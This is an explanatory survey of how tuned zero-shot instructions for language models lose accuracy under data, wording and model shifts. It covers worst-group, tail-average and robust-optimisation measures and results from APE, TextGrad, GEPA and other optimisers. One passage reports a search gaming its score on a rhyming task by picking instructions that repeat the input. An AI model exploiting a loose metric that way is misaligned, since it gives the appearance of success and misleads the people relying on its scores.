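# Zero-shot instructions under distribution shift: how language models' accuracy fails, and methods that aim at worst-case accuracy

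## Instructions, distribution shift and the meanings of worst-case accuracy

A zero-shot instruction is text that tells a large language model what task to do without giving any solved examples, such as "Pick out the animals from the list". The model receives the instruction and an input, then writes an output. Two instructions for the same task can differ widely in accuracy, and it is hard to tell from reading them which will do better on a given model. Developers therefore try many instructions on a set of labelled examples, called the validation set, and keep the one with the highest score. When a program does this search, it is called prompt optimisation.

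The validation examples come from one place and time, and later data may differ from them, which is called a distribution shift. An instruction with high average accuracy on the validation set can do badly after a shift, or on one part of the data where the average hides its low accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is the general name for measures based on where an instruction does worst instead of on its average. The term covers several different quantities, which can rank instructions differently.

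### How a search picks an instruction

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a simple method for searching for instructions. APE shows a language model five input-output pairs, says that a friend read an instruction and wrote the outputs, and has the model complete the text from "The instruction was". Repeated sampling gives a pool of candidates, 50 by default, because returns diminished as the pool grew from 4 to 128. APE then places each candidate in front of labelled inputs, runs the model, and measures the share of outputs that match the correct answer. To save computation, it scores the whole pool on a few examples before evaluating the promising candidates on more, then selects the highest scorer. An optional extra round, in which a model rewords the best candidates and APE scores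 the new versions, added little.

On InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, the chosen instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on each of 24 small language tasks. Later optimisers use more sophisticated search methods. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared six of them, including three in current use, on chess puzzles. GEPA keeps the prompts that do best on particular subsets of the examples and has a model rewrite them based on their errors. MIPROv2 proposes instructions and solved examples together and uses a statistical model to choose which combination to try next. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts and turns the differences into rules. All three can add solved examples to the prompt, so the prompts they produce are often not strictly zero-shot.

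Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, write the usual objective as an expected score under one distribution. In a notation that will serve for the rest of the definitions:

$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{v}\ \mathrm{Acc}(v;P),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(v;P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[s(v,x,y)\big]$$

$v$ is an instruction, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct answer. The score $s$ is 1 if the model's output is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $P$ is the distribution from which the validation examples are drawn. In practice, the average over a finite validation set estimates the expectation.

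This objective depends only on $P$ and $s$, and a search will exploit any looseness in either. One of APE's 24 tasks was to write a word that rhymes with the input. Four of the five instructions that APE selected in effect told the model to repeat the input with different capitalization. Every word rhymes with itself, so these instructions scored 99 or 100%, compared with 55% for one that plainly asked for a rhyme. When Zhou and colleagues added solved examples with real rhymes to the prompt, one of the instructions that had scored 100% fell to 3%.

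Even when the score is sound, its mean doesn't show how failures are distributed. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot for which the prompt with the highest average helpfulness on validation data also produces unacceptably toxic replies for some users.

### What can change after tuning

The data used for tuning are the source, and the different data used for testing are the target. The wording of the instruction can also change while the data stay the same. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, InstructGPT scored 78.7% when its answer began with "Let's think step by step" and 72.2% when it began with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which means much the same.

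The topic or style of the inputs can change. An instruction tuned to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews may later be used on product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and Li and colleagues found clear losses in performance between those two sets. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes a related shift between the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data and what users ask after release. Both shifts can affect a system at once, since the instruction and the model are tuned separately.

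Correct answers can differ between datasets in their proportions or in their type. Among the sentiment datasets Li and colleagues used, IMDB and Amazon had the same label proportions, while Yelp's differed. To test a change of type, they split DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, into questions answered with a number and questions answered with a span of text. An instruction tuned on the numerical questions may well push the model to answer with a number, which is no use on the text questions.

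Difficulty can also shift. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on three-object puzzles and tested them on the same puzzles with five and seven objects. They also tuned prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on two related sets. They argue that prompts fail under such shifts because optimisers accumulate narrow rules. For a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" helps with almost any input, whereas a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the input includes tomatoes. A prompt full of narrow rules may still do well on new examples from the source, so an ordinary held-out test will not catch the problem. Fu and colleagues measure it by the gap between loss on the target and loss on the training data. Part of that gap comes from the puzzles rather than the prompt, because seven-object puzzles are harder under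 any instruction.

The task itself may change. In the chess study, SIMBA raised the puzzle accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, from 26.3% to 33.9%. Lesort and colleagues then had the model play up to ten moves against a strong chess engine from standard openings, and measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice. The average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, which is within the noise, and two other models with improved puzzle scores showed no significant gain in play either. Solving a puzzle depends on spotting a tactic, and most opening positions do not contain one.

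Finally, the model can change while the instruction stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues saw a significant drop when they moved instructions from InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, and again in the other direction. The recent evidence is mixed. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 pairings of a tuned prompt with a model it was not tuned for, and mean accuracy rose in 31 of them. This may be because their chess baseline was a single bare sentence, which left room for almost any sensible guidance to help. But the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change of −1.4% in accuracy for system prompts moved between models on ANLI, a set of hard inference questions. Nearly one prediction in ten changed, so most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

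### Four quantities called worst-case

Suppose a developer has two candidate instructions and a validation set of three equal-sized groups, such as reviews of restaurants, films and household goods.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction B | 80% | 78% | 76% | 78% |

APE would return A. Whether a worst-case measure would reverse the choice depends on which one the developer takes.

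**Worst-wording accuracy** is the accuracy of the least favourable phrasing. If $W(v)$ is a set of instructions with the same meaning as $v$, it is

$$\min_{v'\in W(v)}\mathrm{Acc}(v';P)$$

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, use a harsher version. Real users often run the task and its details together in a single message, with no separate instruction to reword, so they paraphrased each whole query ten ways. They took the lowest score among the eleven versions of each query and only then averaged over queries:

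$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x'\in W(x)} s(x')\Big]$$

The order of the two operations matters. Suppose a model answers one half of the data correctly under one phrasing and only the other half correctly under a second. Its accuracy is 50% under each phrasing, so the first formula gives 50%, but the second gives zero because the model gets every input wrong under one of the phrasings. Both formulas also depend on which paraphrases are included. Adding paraphrases can lower the result but never raise it, so a figure from ten paraphrases is not comparable with one from a hundred. Neither formula tests shifts in the data, because the inputs keep their meaning throughout. The table above can't be used to calculate either figure, since A and B each appear in only one wording.

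**Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}(v;P_g)$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and answers within group $g$. It is 55% for A and 76% for B, so B wins easily. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explains why the ordinary average is a weak substitute: large groups dominate it. If group 3 supplied only 5% of the data and the other two split the rest evenly, A would average 90.6% and its worst group would still be at 55%.

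The measure depends on only one group, so an instruction could lose ten points on all the others without changing it. It also leaves out groups that nobody has named. In the chess study, GEPA raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 8.5% to 10.4%, while accuracy on puzzles rated between 1400 and 1600 fell by 0.8 points. A loss that small in one slice of 559 puzzles could be chance, but the researchers could see it only because they had split the puzzles by rating.

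**The tail average** softens the dependence on a single group by taking the mean over a fixed lowest share of them. With $m$ group accuracies sorted from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)}\le\dots\le a_{(m)}$, the average over the lowest $k$ is

$$T_k(v)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_{(i)}(v)$$

With $k=1$ this is worst-group accuracy, and with $k=m$ it is the unweighted mean over groups. With $k=2$ it is 72.5% for A and 77% for B. This measure is called conditional value at risk, a term from finance. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies it to groups in this way.

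The level in conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easy to misread because papers define it differently. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), a level of 0.9 means the hardest 10% of tasks. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training models for unknown groups, uses the level as the share itself, so 0.9 would mean the hardest 90% of the data.

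A tail average also depends on what it is taken over. Zollo and colleagues take it over single responses, which makes sense for a graded score such as toxicity, but for answers that are simply right or wrong it adds no information beyond the mean. If an instruction has 80% accuracy, the lowest fifth of its responses are all errors and average zero, and the average over any larger share $q$ is $1-0.2/q$. Such a measure can never rank B above A, because it depends only on overall accuracy. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates these cases and adds another, in which the tail is taken within each input and then averaged over inputs, so good results on some inputs can offset bad results on others.

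The formula does not specify how large the share should be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) calls choosing its size a nontrivial calibration problem inherent in the measure.

**Worst expected accuracy over an ambiguity set** drops the sorting of groups and asks about whole distributions. The developer names a set $\mathcal{U}(P)$ of distributions that the system might plausibly meet, often all those within some distance of the observed one, and takes the lowest accuracy over the set:

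$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P)}\mathrm{Acc}(v;Q)$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the instruction for which this is highest. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) states the objective in this form for instructions. Suppose the proportions of the three groups can shift, with at most 10 percentage points of the data moving from one group to another. The worst shift for A is from group 1 to group 3, which lowers its accuracy by 4 points to 76%. The same shift lowers B's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 77.6%. With a limit of 5 points, A stays ahead, at 78% against 77.8%. The two are equal at a limit of about 5.6 points, so the choice between them depends on how far the developer expects the proportions to shift.

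Worst-group accuracy and the tail average are both special cases of worst-case accuracy over a set of distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that if the set contains every mixture of the groups, the worst mixture is the worst group, because a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest member. *Just Train Twice* points out that a tail average over examples corresponds to a set that contains every subpopulation of a given size.

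Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad set of distributions leads to overly pessimistic choices, made to guard against distributions that will never occur. A set can also be too narrow, which is easy to miss. If every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the validation examples, and those are all three-object puzzles, then none contains a seven-object puzzle, however large the permitted distance. All four formulas also hold the model fixed, so a figure measured on one model does not apply after the provider replaces it with another.

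## Testing a tuned instruction on data it was not tuned on

When a tuned instruction is moved from source to target, the drop in accuracy depends both on how well the instruction transfers and on how hard the target is. Comparing it with an instruction tuned on the target helps separate the two. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an instruction tuned on Amazon reviews scored 93.5% on Amazon and 75.5% on Yelp. An instruction tuned on Yelp scored only 79.7% there, so about 14 of the 18 points lost reflect how hard the Yelp reviews are. A small drop can also be misleading. The Yelp-tuned instruction lost only 1.3 points on Flipkart, where it scored 78.4%, but an instruction tuned on Flipkart scored 85.1%.

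### The three-way comparison

A fair test holds the target data fixed and changes the instruction. It needs three instructions: one tuned on the source ($v_P$), one tuned on the target ($v_Q$), and a plain one that nobody has tuned ($v_0$). Writing $Q$ for the target distribution, two differences matter:

$$\text{shortfall}=\mathrm{Acc}(v_Q;Q)-\mathrm{Acc}(v_P;Q)$$

$$\text{carried-over gain}=\mathrm{Acc}(v_P;Q)-\mathrm{Acc}(v_0;Q)$$

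The shortfall estimates how much accuracy a developer could gain by labelling some target examples and tuning again. The carried-over gain is how much the original tuning still improves accuracy on the new data, and it is negative if the plain, untuned instruction does better there. If the shortfall is large but the carried-over gain is positive, the tuned instruction is worth keeping until target labels are available. If the carried-over gain is negative, the plain instruction is already the better choice.

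If the target examples used to tune $v_Q$ are also used for the test, the shortfall will look too large. The plain instruction also needs to be scored on held-out source data, because tuning can lower accuracy even without a shift. Fu and colleagues used two optimisers to tune an instruction for CommonGen, a task in which the model writes a sentence containing a given set of words. A GPT-4o judge accepted 87% of the outputs under the starting instruction, and 83% and 84% under the tuned ones. If they had tested only on a different target, they might have attributed that loss to the shift.

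### Thirty pairs of datasets

Li and colleagues used 16 datasets from six tasks. They tuned an instruction on each dataset and tested it on the other datasets for the same task, which gave 30 ordered pairs of source and target. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and the optimiser was APE without its optional rewording round. For three tasks, APE generated six candidate instructions from 36 labelled examples and kept the one that performed best on 36 more. For the other three, it used 9 or 16 examples. They repeated this five times with fresh samples and averaged the results.

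They call a shortfall large when it exceeds 8 points, and six of the 30 pairs have a large one. The largest by far is on DROP, the reading-comprehension dataset that they split by type of answer. On questions answered with a span of text, an instruction tuned on questions with numerical answers had an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, of 20.1, while one tuned on span questions scored 63.1. The other five large shortfalls are between 8 and 11 points, in sentiment analysis and commonsense questions. The shortfall from Yelp to Flipkart, which the researchers chose as their sentiment example for later experiments, is 6.7 points, slightly too small to count as large.

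The main experiment has no plain instruction, but a later part of the paper gives scores for simple human-written ones on three of the pairs. Putting the two together completes the comparison:

| Tuned on | Tested on | Source-tuned | Plain | Target-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, numbers | DROP, text spans | 20.1 | 37.1 | 63.1 |
| Yelp | Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA | OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 60.0 | 80.1 |

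All three pairs show a shortfall, but tuning had different effects. On DROP, the tuned instruction scored 17 points below a plain one that a person wrote without any search. It also scored lower on the numerical questions it was tuned on, with 51.9 against 54.9 for the plain instruction. On Flipkart, the Yelp-tuned instruction scored 1.6 points below the plain one, a difference of two or three reviews in a test set of 150. Tuning had gained only a point on Yelp, so there was little to carry over. The shortfall on Flipkart reflects a gain that seems to come only from tuning on Flipkart examples.

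On OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, the SocialIQA-tuned instruction trails the target-tuned one by 8.9 points, a large gap by the researchers' standard. But it beats the plain instruction by 11.2 points, which is more than half of the target-tuned instruction's gain. A developer who saw only the shortfall might discard the instruction despite this improvement.

These comparisons depend on which plain instruction is used. The researchers also ran the human-written instructions through PromptPerfect, a website that rewrites prompts. The rewritten versions scored 83.3 on Flipkart, 64.0 on OpenbookQA and 26.9 on the DROP text spans. Compared with these versions, the Yelp-tuned instruction looks worse. The DROP one looks much less harmful, since it scores 7 points below the rewritten instruction instead of 17 below the original. It would be safer to test several plain instructions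 and report the range of their scores.

In natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, instructions tuned on a different dataset scored almost as well as those tuned on the target dataset. On ANLI, whose questions are written to fool models, an instruction tuned on MNLI, a standard inference set, scored 45.4%, and one tuned on ANLI itself scored 46.0%. On HANS, which plays a similar role for another inference set, RTE, an instruction tuned on RTE scored 67.2% and one tuned on HANS scored 68.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that language models generalise well enough to cope with such data, but 46% is a poor score on a question with three possible answers. A simpler explanation is that the question and the three possible answers are the same in MNLI and ANLI, so the same instruction suits both, however hard the examples are.

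Sometimes an instruction tuned on other data scored higher than one tuned on the target data. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the OpenbookQA-tuned instruction scored 79.9% and the SocialIQA-tuned one 75.6%. On DROP's numerical questions, the instruction tuned on text spans scored 57.7 and the one tuned on numbers 51.9. This can happen because a target-tuned instruction is only the best of a handful of candidates on a few dozen examples. Its score is a rough estimate of how well an instruction can do on the target, not an upper limit, though the paper later labels it one.

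Accuracy also varied between runs. Flipkart-tuned instructions varied by about 3 points on Flipkart and by 12.5 on Amazon, while IMDB-tuned ones varied by less than a point on IMDB and by 13.4 on Flipkart. Two runs of the same search can therefore return instructions that score about equally well on the source but very differently on the target, and a developer who tunes once gets one of them at random. Using GPT-4, a stronger model, did not remove the problem. Its Yelp-tuned instructions averaged 77.5% on Flipkart, slightly below the older model's average, and varied by 13.7 points.

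### What the instructions asked for

The paper's appendix prints the best of the five instructions for some datasets, and these explain the largest failure. The instruction tuned on DROP's numerical questions was to answer a question from the context, with the output format given as "a numerical value that directly answers the question asked". The one tuned on text spans is the same except that the format is "a single word or phrase". The first format excludes the right answer to nearly every text question. The second also allows a number, so it works on both halves of the dataset. This one phrase causes the 43-point gap, and anyone who compared the instruction with a few target questions would have noticed it.

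Li and colleagues got almost the same score, 20.2, from a second optimiser, APO, which edits an instruction in response to a model's criticisms of it. This isn't independent confirmation, because the instruction they started APO with already told the model to provide only a numerical value.

Something similar happened with the reviews. The printed Flipkart instruction calls for a label of positive or negative, but the Yelp data also have a neutral label. A model will misclassify most examples with a label that its instruction leaves out, and Flipkart-tuned instructions averaged 69.1% on Yelp, 10.6 points below the Yelp-tuned ones. The missing label may also help explain why Yelp-tuned instructions did worse than Flipkart-tuned ones on Flipkart. If few Flipkart reviews are neutral, leaving out "neutral" keeps the model from choosing it wrongly. The researchers did not test this, and the other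 four Flipkart instructions may have been worded differently.

A mismatch in the permitted answers is easy to find and fix. When comparing instructions across datasets, it makes sense to keep the answer format constant, or to write it by hand for each target dataset, and let the search change only the rest of the instruction. Otherwise the test may measure little more than whether the answer format matched the dataset.

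### Can the shift be measured in advance?

A developer would like to know before labelling anything whether an instruction will transfer. Li and colleagues tried two measures of the distance between datasets. Label shift compares how common each answer is in the source and the target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_{y}P_s(y)\,\log\frac{P_s(y)}{P_t(y)}$$

Here $P_s(y)$ and $P_t(y)$ are the shares of label $y$ in the source and target, and $D$ is zero when the shares match. Input similarity is the rank correlation between word counts in the two sets, so it is high when the same words are common in both.

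On the four sentiment datasets, both measures predict transfer fairly well. For every target, the source whose instruction transferred best has the smallest label shift and the highest similarity, though two sources tie on label shift for Yelp. Only similarity ranks all three sources correctly for every target. Yelp's labels are much further from IMDB's than Flipkart's are (1.62 against 0.57), yet the Yelp-tuned instruction did better on IMDB (87.1% against 85.2%).

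These measures are less reliable on the commonsense datasets. Choosing the source by label shift gives the wrong one for two of the three targets, which is not surprising, because the labels are the letters of multiple-choice options, and how often the answer is "A" has little to do with what the questions are about. The paper reports that choosing by similarity gives the best source for all three targets, but its own figures contradict this for OpenbookQA. PIQA is the more similar source (0.69 against 0.62), but SocialIQA gave the better instruction (71.2% against 69.2%). That difference in accuracy is well within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence either way.

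No level of similarity between datasets guarantees that an instruction will transfer without losing accuracy. MuTual and Ubuntu Dialog, two sets of conversations, have a similarity of 0.56, and an instruction tuned on one and tested on the other scored 4 points lower than an instruction tuned on the target dataset. PIQA and SocialIQA have a similarity of 0.57, and the loss was 6.7 points.

To explain why OpenbookQA's instruction beat SocialIQA's on SocialIQA, the researchers looked at n-grams, which are short sequences of words or characters. OpenbookQA has the most varied vocabulary of the three commonsense datasets, and it contains 51% of the distinct words in SocialIQA, slightly more than PIQA does. The researchers argue that a more varied dataset produces a more general instruction. Variety may well help, but vocabulary overlap can't explain the reversal, because SocialIQA overlaps completely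 with itself and its own instruction still lost. With only three datasets, almost any property on which OpenbookQA ranks first would fit the result equally well. On DROP, the wording of the instructions is already enough to explain the reversal.

The researchers leave the question open. For now, testing on a few dozen labelled target examples and reading the instruction are better guides than either measure.

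### Two newer optimisers against a plain instruction

Fu and colleagues tested a plain instruction on every target, which the main experiment with APE did not do. They used two optimisers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, as baselines for their own method, TextReg. TextGrad has a model criticise the outputs on a few examples and then rewrite the prompt to address the criticism. REVOLVE also uses information about how the outputs have changed over earlier steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the training questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and the rewrites. Each run took 12 steps with three examples per step, and the results are averages over four runs.

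The shifts are those described earlier, from three-object puzzles to five- and seven-object ones and from GSM8K to two other arithmetic sets, SVAMP and MultiArith. The logic puzzles ask for the order of some objects, and the tracking puzzles ask where an object ends up after a series of swaps. The plain alternative was a chain-of-thought instruction, which tells the model to think step by step. These are the accuracies for two of the four models they tested:

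| Model | Instruction | Logic, 5 | Logic, 7 | Tracking, 5 | Tracking, 7 | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Plain | 57.0 | 50.5 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| | TextGrad | 46.1 | 46.4 | 83.6 | 92.8 | 80.6 | 86.8 |
| | REVOLVE | 43.4 | 38.7 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 59.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 85.5 | 96.0 |
| | TextGrad | 59.8 | 50.4 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 84.8 | 96.0 |
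| | REVOLVE | 57.7 | 50.6 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 95.3 |

On Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, REVOLVE's instructions were worse than the plain one on all six datasets, by 1.4 to 13.6 points. On Llama-3.1, TextGrad's instructions beat the plain one by 10.9 and 18.2 points on the tracking puzzles and made almost no difference elsewhere. Across all 24 combinations of four models and six datasets, TextGrad's instructions did worse than the plain one in 14 and better in 7, while REVOLVE's did worse in 12 and better in 10. Tuning on easy puzzles with a different model therefore changed accuracy little on average, by −0.9 points for TextGrad and +0.8 for REVOLVE, because a few large gains offset many losses.

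Here too, the fall in accuracy from source to target would have been a poor measure of the effect of tuning, because most of the fall would have happened without it. TextGrad's instructions scored 92.2% on three-object logic puzzles with the model they were tuned on, and averaged 49.8% on five-object puzzles across the four test models, a fall of 42 points. But the starting instruction, which also asks for step-by-step thinking, scored 91.0% on the three-object puzzles, and the plain instruction averaged 55.2% on the five-object ones.

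The problem did not show up on the validation set. The optimisers accepted a rewrite only if accuracy on source validation examples did not drop (or, on GSM8K, dropped by no more than one point). Fu and colleagues also tested intermediate prompts on the seven-object puzzles with two of the models. TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 tokens to 289 over nine steps, and accuracy on those puzzles rose from 42.0% to 43.2%. In the last three steps the prompt grew to 351 tokens and accuracy fell to 39.8%, below its starting level.

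There is one thing that the main comparison can't separate. Every instruction was tuned on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on a different model, so the model and the data changed together. REVOLVE's losses on Phi-3.5 might come from rules that suit only three-object puzzles, or from advice that suits Qwen2.5 and confuses Phi, or from both. A smaller experiment in the appendix helps a little. The researchers tuned again on three-object tracking puzzles, this time with the test model itself answering the training questions, and tested on seven objects:

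| Model | Optimiser | Plain | Tuned on Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned on the test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TextGrad | 36.5 | 38.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | REVOLVE | 36.5 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | TextGrad | 89.1 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | REVOLVE | 89.1 | 87.7 | 90.9 |

For Llama-3, using the right model added 5 to 10 points, and the instructions then carried over well to harder puzzles. For Phi-3.5, it turned REVOLVE's small loss into a small gain, although with 250 test puzzles either could be chance. So at least some of the apparent failure on harder data came from the change of model. No such experiment exists for the logic puzzles, where Phi-3.5 lost the most, so the cause of those losses is unknown. A developer who has to change both model and data can avoid this uncertainty by testing each change alone before testing them together.

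### Changing the inputs and keeping the instruction

Editing the inputs gives more control than swapping one dataset for another, which changes topic, length, style and difficulty all at once. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each an original and a variant with the same answer. About half of the variants change the characters' names, and the rest write the numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The instruction and the arithmetic stay the same, so harder problems can't explain a fall in accuracy.

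The study counts a flip when the model gets the original problem right and the variant wrong. That count alone overstates fragility, because the model will also get some variants right after missing the originals. If a model loses 40 problems and gains 38 when the names are changed, its answers are unstable but its accuracy has hardly changed. Reporting changes in both directions distinguishes instability from a real loss of accuracy.

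*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) has results for more recent models on a suite of 4,473 altered tests, graded into five levels of severity. From the unaltered questions to the most severe level, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Original | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% |
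| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 41% |

These large falls don't show that the models are fragile in general, because accuracy declines gently through the first four levels and nearly all the loss comes at the fifth. That level contains questions with an impossible premise, on which every model failed almost completely. Recognizing that a question has no valid answer differs from answering it, so this is closer to a change of task than to a change of input. An instruction that allowed the model to reject a question might easily recover much of the loss, or it might recover none. Testing this would require an instruction tuned on such questions. The suite also includes tests with conflicting instructions, so its totals mix changes to the inputs with changes to what the model is told to do.

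### Changing the model and keeping the data

The same three-way comparison works when the model changes instead of the data. The new model is tested with the plain instruction, the one tuned on the old model and the one tuned on the new model. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimiser of that name, reports all three results for a change from Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Averaged over six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 53.0% with untuned prompts, 62.0% with prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B, and 65.2% with prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B therefore gave about three quarters of the gain that came from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini.

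The carried-over gain is uneven across benchmarks. More than half of it comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and where the score rose from 38.0% to 65.7%. On LiveBench-Math, prompts moved from another model gained 1.1 points, compared with 5.9 for prompts tuned on the model itself. Advice on multi-step search probably helps any model, while advice that corrects one model's mistakes in mathematics may not help another.

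*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that prompts often fail to transfer between models. It tested prompts on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and compared each model's own best prompt with one moved from another model. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best prompt for GPT-5 scored 68.7%, while Llama's own best prompt scored 79.5%. On GPT-5, Llama's prompt scored 97.0% and GPT-5's own scored 99.4%. On o3, a prompt moved from GPT-4o scored 92.3% and o3's own scored 98.4%. These figures show only how far the moved prompts fall short of the native ones. The moved prompts could still be much better than untuned ones, and GEPA's results would also look like a failure if the untuned score were left out.

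Studies that compare prompts moved to a new model with untuned prompts report mixed results. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks usually beat the initial prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The gains were generally smaller than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases the moved prompt did worse than the initial one. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations, then used them on Gemma-4-12B. There, one version of the tuned system nearly always beat the untuned system, but another version, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse than the untuned system in most settings. On the inference questions of *Surrogate Fidelity*, moved prompts did slightly worse than untuned ones on average.

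A prompt tuned for one model can work better on a second model than prompts tuned for the second model itself. In the chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent open-weight model, solved 14.5% of puzzles with the bare starting prompt and 16.3% with the prompt from the best of six optimisers. It solved 17.6% with a prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that only chooses from a list of legal moves. Jev's prompt helped all six of the other models, though in some cases by a fraction of a point. The DeepSeek result is the most striking of 49 pairings, so luck probably inflates it. The researchers also chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the same test puzzles, which slightly favours the transferred prompts.

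The native score, like the target-tuned one earlier, depends on how good the search for the instruction was. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad's native prompts averaged 59.1% and MIPROv2's averaged 58.7%, both below the 62.0% that GEPA's prompts moved from Qwen3-8B achieved. Compared with either native score, the moved prompts would seem to have no shortfall. A developer who reports a small shortfall should therefore say which optimiser produced the native instruction and how much searching it did.

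## Measuring sensitivity to wording

An instruction can work well on new data and still fail when someone rewords it. Users phrase the same request in many ways, and developers edit prompts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. To measure this sensitivity, a tester writes several versions of an instruction or query, checks that they mean the same thing, and runs them on the same inputs with the same model and decoding settings. The tester then scores each answer by its meaning and reports the spread in scores across versions. A mistake in any of these steps can look like a weakness in the model, and some of the largest published spreads probably come from such mistakes.

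### Running the test

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe a reusable procedure for paraphrasing test questions. They had GPT-4.1 Mini paraphrase each question, with hints to change its structure or tone. They dropped any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near copy tests very little. GPT-4.1 Mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People who checked roughly 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the two questions matched in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

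This checking matters because a faulty paraphrase looks just like a failure of the model. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether theorems reworded by GPT-4o were true. They audited 15 rewordings that replaced connectives such as "iff" with phrases such as "exactly when", and 7 of the 15 had changed the meaning. They found the errors by looking for rewordings that at least six of the nine models got wrong after getting the original right. A similar check found four faulty paraphrases in MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The method also flags correct wordings that confuse most models. These are the most important ones to keep in a worst-case test, so a person should read the flagged wordings before deleting any.

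Similarity scores are a weak substitute for asking people whether reworded instructions still ask for the same task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. Its reworded grading instructions had an average similarity of 0.93, on a measure that compares numerical representations of the texts, but human annotators gave them only 76 out of 100 when rating whether they asked for the same task. The models' grades agreed poorly from one wording to another, and some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in what the instructions asked for.

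Decoding settings matter because a model may answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that raw disagreement between two wordings mixes the effect of the wording with the model's own noise. Faghih and colleagues avoided this with deterministic decoding. Where that isn't possible, the tester can run the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases and measure how much the results vary without any rewording.

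The results should include the number of wordings, the lowest, mean and highest scores, and the churn, which is the number of test items whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the wording changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that also separates variation due to the difficulty of the data from variation due to the prompt.

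### From formatting to whole queries

Much of the concern about wording goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which kept the words of the prompt fixed and changed only letter case, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. Its tool, FormatSpread, generates equivalent formats from a set of rules and estimates the accuracy gap between the best and the worst. It uses most of its evaluations on formats that seem likely to be one or the other. With ten formats per task, the median gap was 7.5 points.

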